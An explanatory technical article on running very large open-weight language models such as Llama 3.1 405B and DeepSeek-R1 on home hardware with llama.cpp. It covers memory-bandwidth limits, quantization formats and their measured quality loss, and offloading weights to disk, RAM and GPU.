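# Running Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 on personal hardware with llama.cpp

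## What makes a model of 400 billion parameters hard to run at home?

llama.cpp is a free, open-source program for running large language models on computers that people own. A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. To run one, a program multiplies those numbers into a representation of the text so far, obtains a prediction of the next token (a short word, or part of one), adds that token to the text and starts again. Programmers call this inference. Companies such as OpenAI do it on their own servers and sell access. Since 2024, however, Meta, DeepSeek and others have published the weights of models with 400 billion parameters or more, and anyone may download such an open-weight model and try to run it at home. The weights may not fit in the machine's memory, and even where they fit, the machine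 may take too long to read them.

### A program for ordinary computers

Georgi Gerganov started ggml, a small mathematical library in the programming language C, in September 2022, partly for work and partly for practice, according to *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*. He was then a software developer in Sofia and, as he told the podcast The Changelog in March 2023, "a non-believer" in neural networks. The library ran OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper well on a Mac. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Gerganov calculated that at 4 bits per parameter, the largest would need about 40 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which some MacBooks had.

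Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in an evening. Simon Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, dates the first release to 10 March and quotes its original aim, to run the model "using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits and loses some precision. Within three days, other people had the smallest LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory at about ten seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow for conversation, and hobbyists still find that a model they can run may be too slow to be useful.

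Meta's own code for LLaMA needed NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and their software. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp for ordinary processors and Apple's chips, in plain C and C++ with no third-party libraries to install, because he thought every extra step would drive people away. In Debian's *README.md*, a later description, the developers promise "minimal setup and state-of-the-art performance" on many kinds of hardware. They still favour Apple's chips, among others, but also support GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and other makers. llama.cpp also powers Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, three popular applications for local models (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*).

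Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in 2023 to support the project, and the company describes its purpose in *GGML* as "large models and high performance on commodity hardware". Hugging Face, which runs the website where most people download open-weight models, bought ggml.ai in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, welcomed the purchase because of Hugging Face's record with open-source software. In September, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, even though llama.cpp had won its first users by running without NVIDIA's hardware. Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use the platform, and Gerganov wrote, in a post that a reader copied to Hacker News, that llama.cpp would remain hardware-agnostic. Some commenters there didn't expect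 these promises to last. Development has continued, and Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced version 1.0.0 on 13 November.

### The two models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them to produce each token.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is larger, with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which most of the parameters are in sub-networks known as experts. Most layers have 256 of these, and a small routing network selects eight of them for each token. One further expert is always used. This design reduces computation but not the space the model needs, because the selection changes from token to token and can't be known in advance, so all 671 billion parameters have to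 remain available.

R1 is also a reasoning model. It often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so a slow machine delays its answers more than those of a model that answers at once.

Somebody who reports running "R1" smoothly on an ordinary laptop has very probably run one of the six "distilled" models that DeepSeek published along with R1, which Ollama also listed under the name deepseek-r1. DeepSeek made them by further training existing Llama models and models from Alibaba's Qwen family on text that R1 had written. They pick up some of R1's manner of reasoning, but they are different, dense models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB at 4 bits per weight, and the full R1 is about a hundred times that size.

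### Will it fit?

The sum Gerganov did in 2023 generalises:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common format for publishing models, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB. Few home computers have a tenth of that. Hobbyists therefore use compressed copies, and a typical file for the 405B model comes to 249 GB, which works out at 4.9 bits per weight. A comparable file for R1 is 404 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight. (Gerganov's 40 GB for 65 billion parameters works out at 4.9 bits too. A nominal 4-bit format needs some extra bits for scale factors, and the running program needs working space.)

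Both files are still too large for a single gaming card. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a top card of the period, has 24 GB of memory, so the 405B file would need eleven of them and the R1 file seventeen, and the conversation itself would take more memory. Both models are easier to fit on a computer with unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the GPU share. Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio, introduced in March 2025, could have up to 512 GB.

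### How fast can it write?

A model that fits may still be slow, for a reason that has little to do with how fast the processor calculates. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every active weight from memory. To produce the next token it has to fetch them again, since no chip has room to keep hundreds of gigabytes next to its arithmetic units. Memory delivers only so many bytes per second, its bandwidth, and this sets a ceiling:

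tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Apple rates that Mac Studio's memory bandwidth at 819 GB per second. Dividing that bandwidth by the dense model's 249 GB gives about 3.3 tokens per second. R1 uses only its 37 billion active parameters for each token, roughly 22 GB, so the same division gives about 37 tokens per second.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
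|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | about 37 billion |
| Size at 16 bits per weight | 810 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Size of compressed file | 249 GB | 404 GB |
| Bytes read per token | 249 GB | about 22 GB |
| Ceiling at 819 GB/s | 3.3 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

DeepSeek-R1 can run about eleven times faster than Llama 3.1 405B despite being larger, provided the machine has enough memory to hold it. Because R1 is a mixture of experts, it could in principle generate 5,000 tokens of reasoning on this machine in a little over two minutes. A dense model of the same size would be limited to 2 tokens per second and would take about 41 minutes.

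The bottleneck is memory speed rather than arithmetic. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* compares the rate at which weights arrive from memory with the rate at which the chip can use them. EXO Labs rates Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip, at 546 GB per second and about 34 trillion arithmetic operations per second. At 4.9 bits per weight, about 0.9 trillion weights arrive each second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip could use 17 trillion per second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, because they can process weights nearly twenty times faster than memory can supply them.

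In August 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, that a MacBook with an M2 chip should be only about 20 times slower for a single user than NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. The A100 has about 200 times the M2's computing power but only about 20 times its memory bandwidth. The figure of 200 is rough, since it compares integer operations on one chip with floating-point operations on the other, but the argument depends only on the bandwidth ratio.

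All this applies to generation, when the model produces its output. It must first process the user's prompt, and arithmetic limits the speed of that phase more than memory bandwidth does. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to hundreds of tokens together. The primer *On-device Transformers* also divides the process into a parallel, compute-intensive first phase and a sequential second one. On the M4 Max figures, arithmetic becomes the limit once a dense model handles about twenty tokens at a time. A 1,000-token prompt requires about 810 trillion operations with the 405B model, which would take the M4 Max 24 seconds if it had enough memory. With 37 billion active parameters, the same prompt would take a little over 2 seconds.

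By EXO Labs' figures, the M4 Max has more than half the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090 but only about a tenth of its computing power. A Mac therefore generates text at a decent speed but processes prompts slowly. Someone who wants to paste in long documents will notice the slow prompt processing more than the generation speed.

The capacity formula leaves out the operating system and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and grows as the text gets longer. The speed formula assumes that the memory delivers its full rated bandwidth, which it never quite does, and that reading the cache, calculating and passing data between devices take no time. The 22 GB figure for R1 also assumes that all weights have the same number of bits, but makers of compressed files often give more bits to the parts that every token uses. Nearly all of these omitted factors push real speeds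 below the ceiling. Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in a single pass, so that one reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

### Two tests on Apple computers

EXO Labs, a London start-up, makes software that joins several computers into one. The software is separate from llama.cpp, but the hardware limits the speed, so the same limit should hold for either program. The company linked eight M4 Pro Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each, 512 GB in all, and ran three models at 4 bits. One was DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, so they have the same design and size, and V3's speed per token also applies to R1.

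If the eight machines work in turn, each holding an eighth of the model and passing its result to the next, only one machine's memory is in use at a time. The cluster then reads no faster than a single Mac mini, which Apple rates at 273 GB per second. The prediction, which assumes exactly 4 bits per weight, compares with EXO Labs' measurements as follows.

| Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
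|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 18.5 GB | 14.8 | 5.37 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | 7.8 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 202.5 GB | 1.35 | 0.88 | 65% |

The formula predicts the correct order of speeds, including the surprising result that a model of 671 billion parameters runs faster than one of 70 billion. But it overstates the gap, predicting that DeepSeek V3 would be eleven times as fast as Llama 405B when the measured ratio is six. A fixed delay per token would explain this. Seven handovers across a network take about the same time whether the model reads 18 GB or 200 GB, so they slow the model that reads the least proportionally more. With a delay of 0.09 seconds per token and memory running at 70% of its rated speed, the formula matches all three measurements to within about 6%. Fitting two adjustable numbers to three measurements is a weak test, but neither number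 is implausible.

The wait before the first token tracks the number of active parameters less closely. It was 29.7 seconds for Llama 405B, 3.1 for Llama 70B and 2.9 for DeepSeek V3. If it depended only on the amount of arithmetic, Llama 70B would have taken nearly twice as long as DeepSeek V3. One likely reason it didn't is that different tokens in a prompt use different experts, so a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek V3 has to read far more than its 37 billion active parameters while processing the prompt and loses part of its advantage.

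In late 2024, VentureBeat reported that EXO Labs had connected two MacBook Pros with M3 chips and run Llama 3.1 405B at more than 5 tokens per second. The article doesn't give the memory size, bandwidth or number of bits per weight. The best M3 laptops had 128 GB of memory and 400 GB per second of bandwidth, so a pair could just hold the model at 4 bits and, working in turn, generate at most about 2 tokens per second. Even if both machines read their halves of the model at once, with no delay between them, they could not exceed 4. Scaling up the Mac minis' result by bandwidth alone suggests about 1.3.

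The laptops, working in turn, could reach 5 tokens per second if they read only 80 GB of weights per token, but that would mean compressing the model to 1.6 bits per weight. Speculative decoding could also reach that speed if each pass of the large model yielded an average of at least 2.5 tokens. VentureBeat mentions neither method. Without the settings, its figure is poor evidence of what two laptops can do with this model in ordinary use. The 0.88 tokens per second measured on eight Mac minis is a safer guide to the speed of a dense model this size.

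## How far can the weights be compressed, and what is lost?

Compressing a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values it can take from about 65,000 to 16, so the loss depends a good deal on which 16 values the format allows. llama.cpp chooses them separately for each small group of weights, and its contributors have found ways to compress weights to well below 4 bits.

### Rounding weights in blocks

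The simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one scale. The code in the source file *ggml quants* finds the weight furthest from zero in each block and divides it by −8 to get the scale. It then divides every weight in the block by that scale, rounds the result to a whole number between −8 and 7, and stores the number in 4 bits. To restore a weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

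Suppose the weight furthest from zero is −0.160. The scale is then 0.02, and six of the 32 weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.160 | 0 |
| 0.118 | 5.90 | 6 | 0.120 | +0.002 |
| 0.053 | 2.65 | 3 | 0.060 | +0.007 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.040 | −0.009 |
| 0.004 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |
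| 0.155 | 7.75 | 7 | 0.140 | −0.015 |

Rounding normally moves a weight by no more than half the scale, here 0.01. The last weight moves further because it should round to 8, but the format's largest value is 7.

The scale takes 16 bits and the 32 weights take 128, so a block takes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. If this block also contained −0.8, the scale would be 0.1, and the program would restore both 0.118 and 0.053 as 0.1 and turn −0.031 into zero. Smaller blocks limit that damage but need more scales. Each bit removed also roughly quadruples the average squared error, by the standard approximation set out in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026).

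### k-quants, i-quants and the importance matrix

Iwan Kawrakow (ikawrakow on GitHub) wrote the formats that have largely replaced Q4_0. He added the k-quants to llama.cpp in 2023 in *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, which credits Gerganov as co-author. *Llamas on the Web* (2026), a paper on running llama.cpp's formats in a browser, says the design decisions behind the formats "were never explicitly laid out", so the code is the best guide.

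k-quants compress the scales as well as the weights. In Q4_K, 256 weights form a super-block of eight blocks. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, which lets the sixteen values cover the range the block actually uses instead of a range centred on zero. Two 16-bit numbers, shared by the super-block, convert the small scales and minimums back to full size. By the layout in llama.cpp's *ggml quants* header, that makes 1,024 bits for the weights, 96 for the blocks' scales and minimums and 32 for the shared numbers. The total is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits each, the same as Q4_0.

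The minimums reduce the damage from compression. Developers usually measure this damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a test text. A perplexity of 7 is as bad as guessing among seven equally likely tokens. On the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to llama.cpp's built-in list, Q4_0 raised perplexity by 0.22 and the k-quant Q4_K_S raised it by 0.10, though the files were almost the same size.

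Q4_K_M, the most familiar of these formats, stores most of the model in Q4_K and some sensitive parts in the 6-bit Q6_K, which is why the 249 GB file of Llama 3.1 405B averages 4.9 bits per weight. This is a reduction by a factor of 3.3 from Meta's 16-bit release. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation gives the original size as 1,625.1 GB, which would make the factor 6.5, but that size assumes 32 bits per weight.

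At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and rounding the weights one at a time becomes very crude. Kawrakow's i-quants round them in groups, using a codebook, a fixed table of patterns. He took the idea from QuIP#, an academic compression method. Kawrakow (2024), in *SOTA 3-bit quants*, works out the arithmetic for the format IQ3_XXS:

- The codebook has 256 patterns, each giving the magnitudes of four weights. The program finds the pattern closest to each group of four and stores its number, which takes 8 bits.
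- The signs take 7 bits for every eight weights. The program makes the number of minus signs even, flipping one if it has to, so seven signs determine the eighth.
- A block of 32 weights therefore takes 64 bits for patterns and 28 for signs. A 4-bit scale brings the total to 96, or 3 bits per weight, and a further 16-bit scale for every 256 weights raises the average to 3.0625.

For Llama 2 70B, the new file was 4% smaller than the k-quant Kawrakow compared it with and had lower perplexity (3.73 against 3.78). He used one codebook for all models so that people could compress a model on ordinary hardware. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model took a minute and a half on his CPU, while AQLM, a competing academic method, needs a training run on a GPU.

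i-quants can be slow, however, because looking up patterns in a large table suits modern GPUs better than CPUs. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, Kawrakow describes a later 3-bit format with a much smaller table, which generated text 2.37 times as fast as llama.cpp's comparable i-quant on a desktop processor. That is a considerable difference to someone who runs most of a very large model on the CPU.

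Kawrakow also added the importance matrix, which improves the rounding in either family. Each weight multiplies an input, so an error in the weight changes the output by the error times the input. Weights with large inputs need more accuracy. llama.cpp's imatrix tool runs the model on a sample text and records the squares of the inputs. The quantizer can then try several scales for each block and keep the one that minimises

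sum of (average squared input) × (original weight − restored weight)²

If one weight's inputs are typically ten times as large as another's, its squared error counts a hundred times as much.

Hobbyists used these tools to make much smaller versions of Llama 405B. *Llama 3.1 405B Quants and llama.cpp versions that is used for quantization*, by etemiz, lists four, and the smallest would fit in a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

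| Llama 3.1 405B | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit original | 1,625.1 GB | 32 |
| Q4_K_M | 249.1 GB | 4.9 |
| IQ3_XXS | 157.7 GB | 3.1 |
| IQ2_XXS | 109.0 GB | 2.2 |
| IQ1_M | 95.1 GB | 1.9 |
| IQ1_S | 86.8 GB | 1.7 |

Even the "1-bit" files average nearly 2 bits per weight, because they also store scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. etemiz gave no measurements of their quality. In llama.cpp's own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the IQ1_S file was less than half the size of the Q4_K_M file but generated text only 11% faster.

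### How Unsloth cut DeepSeek-R1 to 131 GB

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Daniel and Michael Han, who run the model-training software company Unsloth, published compressed versions of it. *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (Han and Han, 2025) lists the original at 720 GB and the smallest version at 131 GB. DeepSeek had released R1 at 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 4 bits only halves its size, whereas compressing a 16-bit model to 4 bits reduces it to a quarter.

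Compressing every layer to about 1.6 bits broke the model, which repeated the same few words without end. The brothers therefore compressed different parts by different amounts, which they called dynamic quantization:

| Part of R1 | Share of weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the expert weights | about 88% | about 1.58 |
| Attention, which relates tokens to one another | under 5% | 4 or 6 |
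| Shared experts, which every token uses | 1.5% | 6 |
| First three layers, which are dense | 0.5% | 4 or 6 |

They also kept more bits for the down-projections in the first three to six expert layers. An expert has three weight matrices and computes

output = (f(x · W_gate) × (x · W_up)) · W_down

where x is the input and f is a simple fixed function. Multiplying the two bracketed results can produce very large numbers, and the down-projection, W_down, has to scale them back. The brothers argued that errors there do the most harm, and cited earlier research that had found nearly all of a model's most critical weights in these matrices. The routing networks stayed at 32 bits.

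This works well on a mixture of experts because the parts that need precision are small, so doubling the bits for 5% of the weights adds little to the file size. The brothers used Kawrakow's low-bit formats and an importance matrix made by another hobbyist, Bartowski. The files ran in ordinary llama.cpp.

To test the result, they asked each version to write the game Flappy Bird in Python. They ran one prompt with three random seeds and scored each program on ten criteria, such as whether the bird's shape varied and whether the program ran.

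| Dynamic file | Average score | Uniform file | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 GB | 6.92 | 133 GB | 0 |
| 158 GB | 9.08 | 149 GB | 1.67 |
| 183 GB | 9.17 | 175 GB | 6.17 |

The gap between 6.92 and 0 is too large to be due to luck, and it supports the claim that how the bits are distributed among the weights matters at this size. But the test is weak evidence of how good the compressed R1 is. A company that publishes the files chose the prompt, wrote the criteria and awarded the marks, including half marks. Flappy Bird is also a common programming exercise, so a damaged model might still reproduce it from its training data. The tables include no score for the uncompressed R1, so they don't show how much was lost in compression.

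The individual results are worse than the average score suggests. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* reports that none of the three programs from the 131 GB file ran as written. Each had an error in a line that set the `score` variable, such as "score =B4", but lost only one point out of ten for it. Unsloth estimated that about one token in 8,000 was wrong and suggested a sampling setting to suppress such errors. All three programs from the 158 GB file ran, so the larger file seems worth the extra 27 GB.

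### What standard benchmarks show

In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom tested compressed DeepSeek models on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so the results include any errors that built up over R1's long reasoning. The table gives file sizes in GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB), so the 377 GiB file is the 404 GB version of R1 from the previous section.

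| Model and format | Size | Bits per weight | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8-bit original | – | 8 | 77.5 | 64.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| R1, Q4_K_M | 377 GiB | 4.82 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| R1, Q3_K_M | 298 GiB | 3.81 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| R1, Unsloth's largest dynamic file | 212 GiB | 2.70 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| V3, 8-bit original | – | 8 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 88.1 | 75.5 |
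| V3, Q2_K_L | 228 GiB | 2.91 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 84.3 | 68.7 |

R1 lost 0.7% of its average score at 4.8 bits per weight and 1.8% in llama.cpp's standard 3-bit format. The 0.7% loss is hard to tell from chance, because AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems and scores on it varied by several points between runs.

Below 3 bits the results split. Unsloth's file lost only 0.9%, while V3 in llama.cpp's standard 2-bit format lost 8.9% despite a larger file. V3's AIME score fell by more than half, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only four points. An updated V3 from March 2025 showed the same pattern on AIME, dropping from 57.9 to 31.3. (The paper reports an overall loss of 14.66% for that model, but its own averages imply 14.1%, or 11.4% with the weighting used above.)

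The weighted average also understates the damage for someone who wants a reasoning model, because three multiple-choice exams make up more than half of its weight and AIME less than 4%.

The two low-bit files may perform differently because of how they store the attention and shared-expert weights. Both store most of the expert weights at 2 bits, and the standard format even uses 3 bits for the experts' down-projections. But it also cuts much of the attention and the shared expert to 2 bits, where Unsloth kept 4 or 6. This fits the Han brothers' account of which parts are sensitive. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues tested one file on R1 and the other on V3, though the two models have the same design.

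Zhao and colleagues applied the same principle at 3 bits, giving extra precision to selected parts of the model, including some of the down-projections. Their version of R1 averaged 3.59 bits per weight and lost only 0.3%, less than the larger standard 3-bit file lost. They were testing their own method, but on the same benchmarks as everything else.

They did not test the widely publicized 131 GB file. Its true size is probably about 141 GB, since the 2.70 bits per weight they report for Unsloth's "212 GB" file fits that size only if Unsloth counts in GiB. The smallest version would then have 1.7 bits per weight, a full bit less than anything in the table, so the good result at 2.70 bits is weak evidence of how well it works.

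The measurements for Llama 3.1 come from smaller models in the family. Kurt compared thirteen llama.cpp formats on the 8-billion-parameter model. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 69.5 at 16 bits, 69.2 in Q4_K_M and 65.5 in Q3_K_S, the smallest 3-bit format. Arithmetic scores fell most. In Q3_K_S, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 77.6 to 68.3, while the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, dropped by less than a point. Some 5-bit files scored slightly above the original, which Kurt treats as noise. Three of the 5-bit files had the same perplexity but differed by more than three points on GSM8K, so perplexity alone is a poor guide to what a user will notice.

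Kawrakow found that Llama 3.1 70B needs about one more bit per weight than Llama 2 70B for the same relative rise in perplexity. Even at 6 bits per weight, its perplexity rose by 0.65%, compared with 0.1 to 0.15% for earlier models. He attributes this to Meta training the newer model on much more text, so that each weight holds more information. He had no machine that could run the 405B model. If he is right, it might compress better than the 70B, because Meta trained both on a similar amount of text and the 405B has nearly six times as many weights.

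### Models released at 4 bits

By 2026 some developers had begun releasing their models at about 4 bits, which removed the easiest saving. DeepSeek published the experts of V4 Pro, a model with 1.57 trillion parameters, as 4-bit floating-point numbers. llama.cpp copies them into a format called MXFP4, in which 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for 4.25 bits per weight. 6block's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-GGUF*, from a team that publishes compressed models, lists what happens if someone then converts the model to the usual formats:

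| V4 Pro format | Size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 812.7 GiB | – |
| Q8_0 | 1,556.7 GiB | +92% |
| Q6_K | 1,201.9 GiB | +48% |
| Q5_K_M | 1,038.9 GiB | +28% |
| Q4_K_M | 885.6 GiB | +9% |
| IQ4_XS | 787.4 GiB | −3% |

Storing a 4-bit number in 8 bits can't restore detail that DeepSeek has discarded. A hobbyist who habitually chooses the largest file that fits would therefore waste memory and slow down generation, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

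Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.6 so that its weights could adjust to 4-bit rounding. The "full size" file in *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* is 543.6 GiB, or 4.55 bits per weight. It stores the experts in a patched version of Q4_0, because that old format comes close to Moonshot's own.

Making V4 Pro smaller requires quantizing it below 4 bits, and 6block measured perplexity for seven such files. It published five of them and withheld the two IQ2 files.

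| V4 Pro format | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Q3_K_M | 711.3 GiB | 1.62 |
| IQ3_XXS | 577.0 GiB | 1.67 |
| Q2_K | 547.0 GiB | 1.76 |
| IQ2_XS (withheld) | 445 GiB | 4.47 |
| IQ2_XXS (withheld) | 401 GiB | 21.68 |
| IQ1_M | 346.6 GiB | 3.70 |
| IQ1_S | 314.1 GiB | 4.11 |

Quality declines slowly down to about 3 bits per weight and then collapses. The IQ2 files did worse than smaller ones, which suggests a fault in how that format handles this model rather than just a shortage of bits. 6block used only about 6,000 tokens of English text and ran no other benchmarks, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a doubling of perplexity is hard to dismiss. This matters to home users because Apple's 512 GB Mac Studio, which can hold R1 at 4 bits, is too small for the 547 GiB version of V4 Pro, and the only published files that fit are the two 1-bit ones.

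## What happens when the model still does not fit in fast memory?

Even the 131 GB version of R1 is more than five times as large as an RTX 4090's memory, and most home PCs have less than 131 GB of system RAM. llama.cpp users can still run the model by leaving part of the file on disk, dividing it between the GPU and RAM, or spreading it over several computers. All these methods reduce speed because they rely on slower memory or slower connections.

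### Reading weights from disk

A program normally loads a file by copying it from disk into its own memory. With memory mapping (the system call `mmap`), the operating system instead makes the file appear at a range of memory addresses and reads nothing at first. When the program accesses an address whose data is still on disk, the processor raises a page fault. The system then reads the missing page, usually 4,096 bytes, and lets the program continue. It keeps the page in its file cache, which occupies otherwise unused RAM, so the next access is fast. When RAM runs short, it evicts pages, generally those unused the longest.

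Early versions of llama.cpp copied the weights from the file cache into the program's memory, so RAM could hold them twice. Justine Tunney (2023), a volunteer on the project, describes how contributors changed this in a few weeks. Their first attempt used `mmap` but still copied the data, and shortened loading by only 18%. To avoid copying, they needed a file with the same layout as the program's memory. A contributor called Slaren noticed that the smallest LLaMA model already had this layout and added mapping for it. Meta had split the larger models into several files, with pieces of each weight matrix interleaved among them, so Tunney designed a new format and wrote a script to join the pieces. Another contributor, oKatanaaa, worked out how to map model files on Windows.

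Tunney announced that LLaMA now loaded "100x faster using half as much memory". The 100x speedup did not apply to generation. The system still has to read the weights from disk once, and a dense model needs all of them to generate its first token.

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token and goes through its layers in the same order each time. If the file is larger than RAM, the operating system evicts the pages that have gone unused longest, which are the ones the model needs next. A fast drive reads about 7 GB per second, so the 249 GB file of Llama 3.1 405B can take up to 36 seconds per token, and a 300-token answer could take three hours.

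R1 needs much less. Its 37 billion active parameters take about 15 GB, roughly twice what the 131 GB file's average precision would imply, because the file stores the parts that every token uses at higher precision. Those parts, roughly 17 billion parameters, take about 11 GB and stay in the cache after the first token. The drive then only has to supply the selected experts. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts, which is one thirty-second of the expert data, or at most 4 GB. The same drive reads that in about 0.6 seconds at 7 GB per second.

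Mapping also lets machines with little RAM open very large files. In *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine*, a hobbyist describes loading the model in llama.cpp on a PC with a hundredth of the RAM that the uncompressed weights would need.

The drive largely determines how fast such a run goes. anonym29, a commenter on Hacker News, used llama.cpp to run Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip. The IQ2_XXS file took 326 GB. GPU memory held about 64 GB of its layers, and llama.cpp read most of the rest from a drive at 1.6 to 2.0 GB per second. The model generated 0.22 tokens per second, or one every 4.5 seconds. This is close to what the drive's speed would predict, since Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, about 10 GB of this file, and reading them all from the drive would take at least five seconds. Prompt processing ran at 0.35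 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token prompt would take about 48 minutes.

ubergarm (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 671B on ktransformers*, measured R1 itself running partly from disk, but in KTransformers, a different program that also uses memory mapping. The PC had an RTX 3090 Ti with 24 GB, 96 GB of RAM and a newer, faster drive. It generated about 3.2 tokens per second from Unsloth's 212 GiB file, which is nearly twice the size of the RAM and GPU memory combined.

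Faster disks may not help. On another machine, ubergarm found that a four-drive array was no faster than a single drive in either KTransformers or llama.cpp. In *Local R1 inferencing optimization discussion thread*, ubergarm blames the Linux file cache, which can't request data fast enough to keep such drives busy. The cache handles data in pages of 4,096 bytes, so four gigabytes is about a million pages. ubergarm suggests using larger pages or bypassing the cache, though bypassing it would take more work and make the program less portable.

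### Dividing the model between GPU and RAM

Someone with a gaming GPU and plenty of RAM can put some of the model's layers on the GPU and leave the rest to the CPU. Daniel and Michael Han gave a rule for choosing the number of layers for R1, which has 61:

layers on the GPU = GPU memory ÷ file size × 61 − 4

For a 24 GB card and the 131 GB file, that gives 24 ÷ 131 × 61 − 4, or about 7 layers. Each layer takes a little over 2 GB, so subtracting four leaves 8 to 9 GB for the KV cache and working space.

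A Hacker News user called smcleod followed their instructions with two RTX 3090s, which have 48 GB in total, and left the rest of the model in RAM. smcleod reported around 4 tokens per second with room for 8,000 tokens of text, and fitted one or two more layers than the rule allowed. smcleod called the result usable, but not something to use daily, and didn't say which of the compressed files was used.

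Moving whole layers to the GPU saves little time if most of them stay on the CPU. The layers run in sequence, so the GPU finishes its seven quickly and then waits for the CPU to run the other 54. Moving whole layers also fills the GPU's memory mostly with experts that any given token doesn't use.

For a mixture of experts, it is better to put the attention weights and other always-used parts of every layer on the GPU and leave the experts in RAM. The GPU then holds only weights that are read for every token, and only the few selected experts are read from the slower RAM. The comparison below is for a desktop PC with enough RAM for the 131 GB file. It assumes 88 GB per second for the RAM, the figure ubergarm gives for the desktop PC, and about 1,000 GB per second for the GPU.

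| Placement of R1's weights | Read from RAM per token | Read from GPU memory per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in RAM | 15 GB | 0 | 5.9 |
| 7 of 61 layers on the GPU | 13.3 GB | 1.7 GB | 6.6 |
| Experts in RAM, the rest on the GPU | 4 GB | 11 GB | 18 |

A dense model gains nothing comparable from this, because it has no large group of weights that most tokens leave unused.

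In early 2025 llama.cpp supported this kind of placement only in experimental code. By August, Daniel and Michael Han (2025) were recommending it in their standard instructions, *Run DeepSeek-V3.1 Dynamic 1-bit GGUFs*. Their command assigns every layer to the GPU, then uses `-ot ".ffn_.*_exps.=CPU"` to send any weights whose names mark them as experts back to RAM. A later option, `--n-cpu-moe`, does this for a chosen number of layers.

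KTransformers offered this kind of placement earlier, and ubergarm compared the two programs on a workstation with a 24-core Threadripper processor, 256 GB of RAM and a 48 GB RTX A6000. On a short prompt, R1 ran at 8.63 tokens per second in llama.cpp and 15.0 in KTransformers, which needed only 14 GB of the GPU's memory. Placement can't explain the whole difference, because KTransformers also used CUDA graphs, which let a program submit a recorded series of GPU operations at once instead of launching each separately. Without them, its speed fell to 9.0 tokens per second, close to llama.cpp's.

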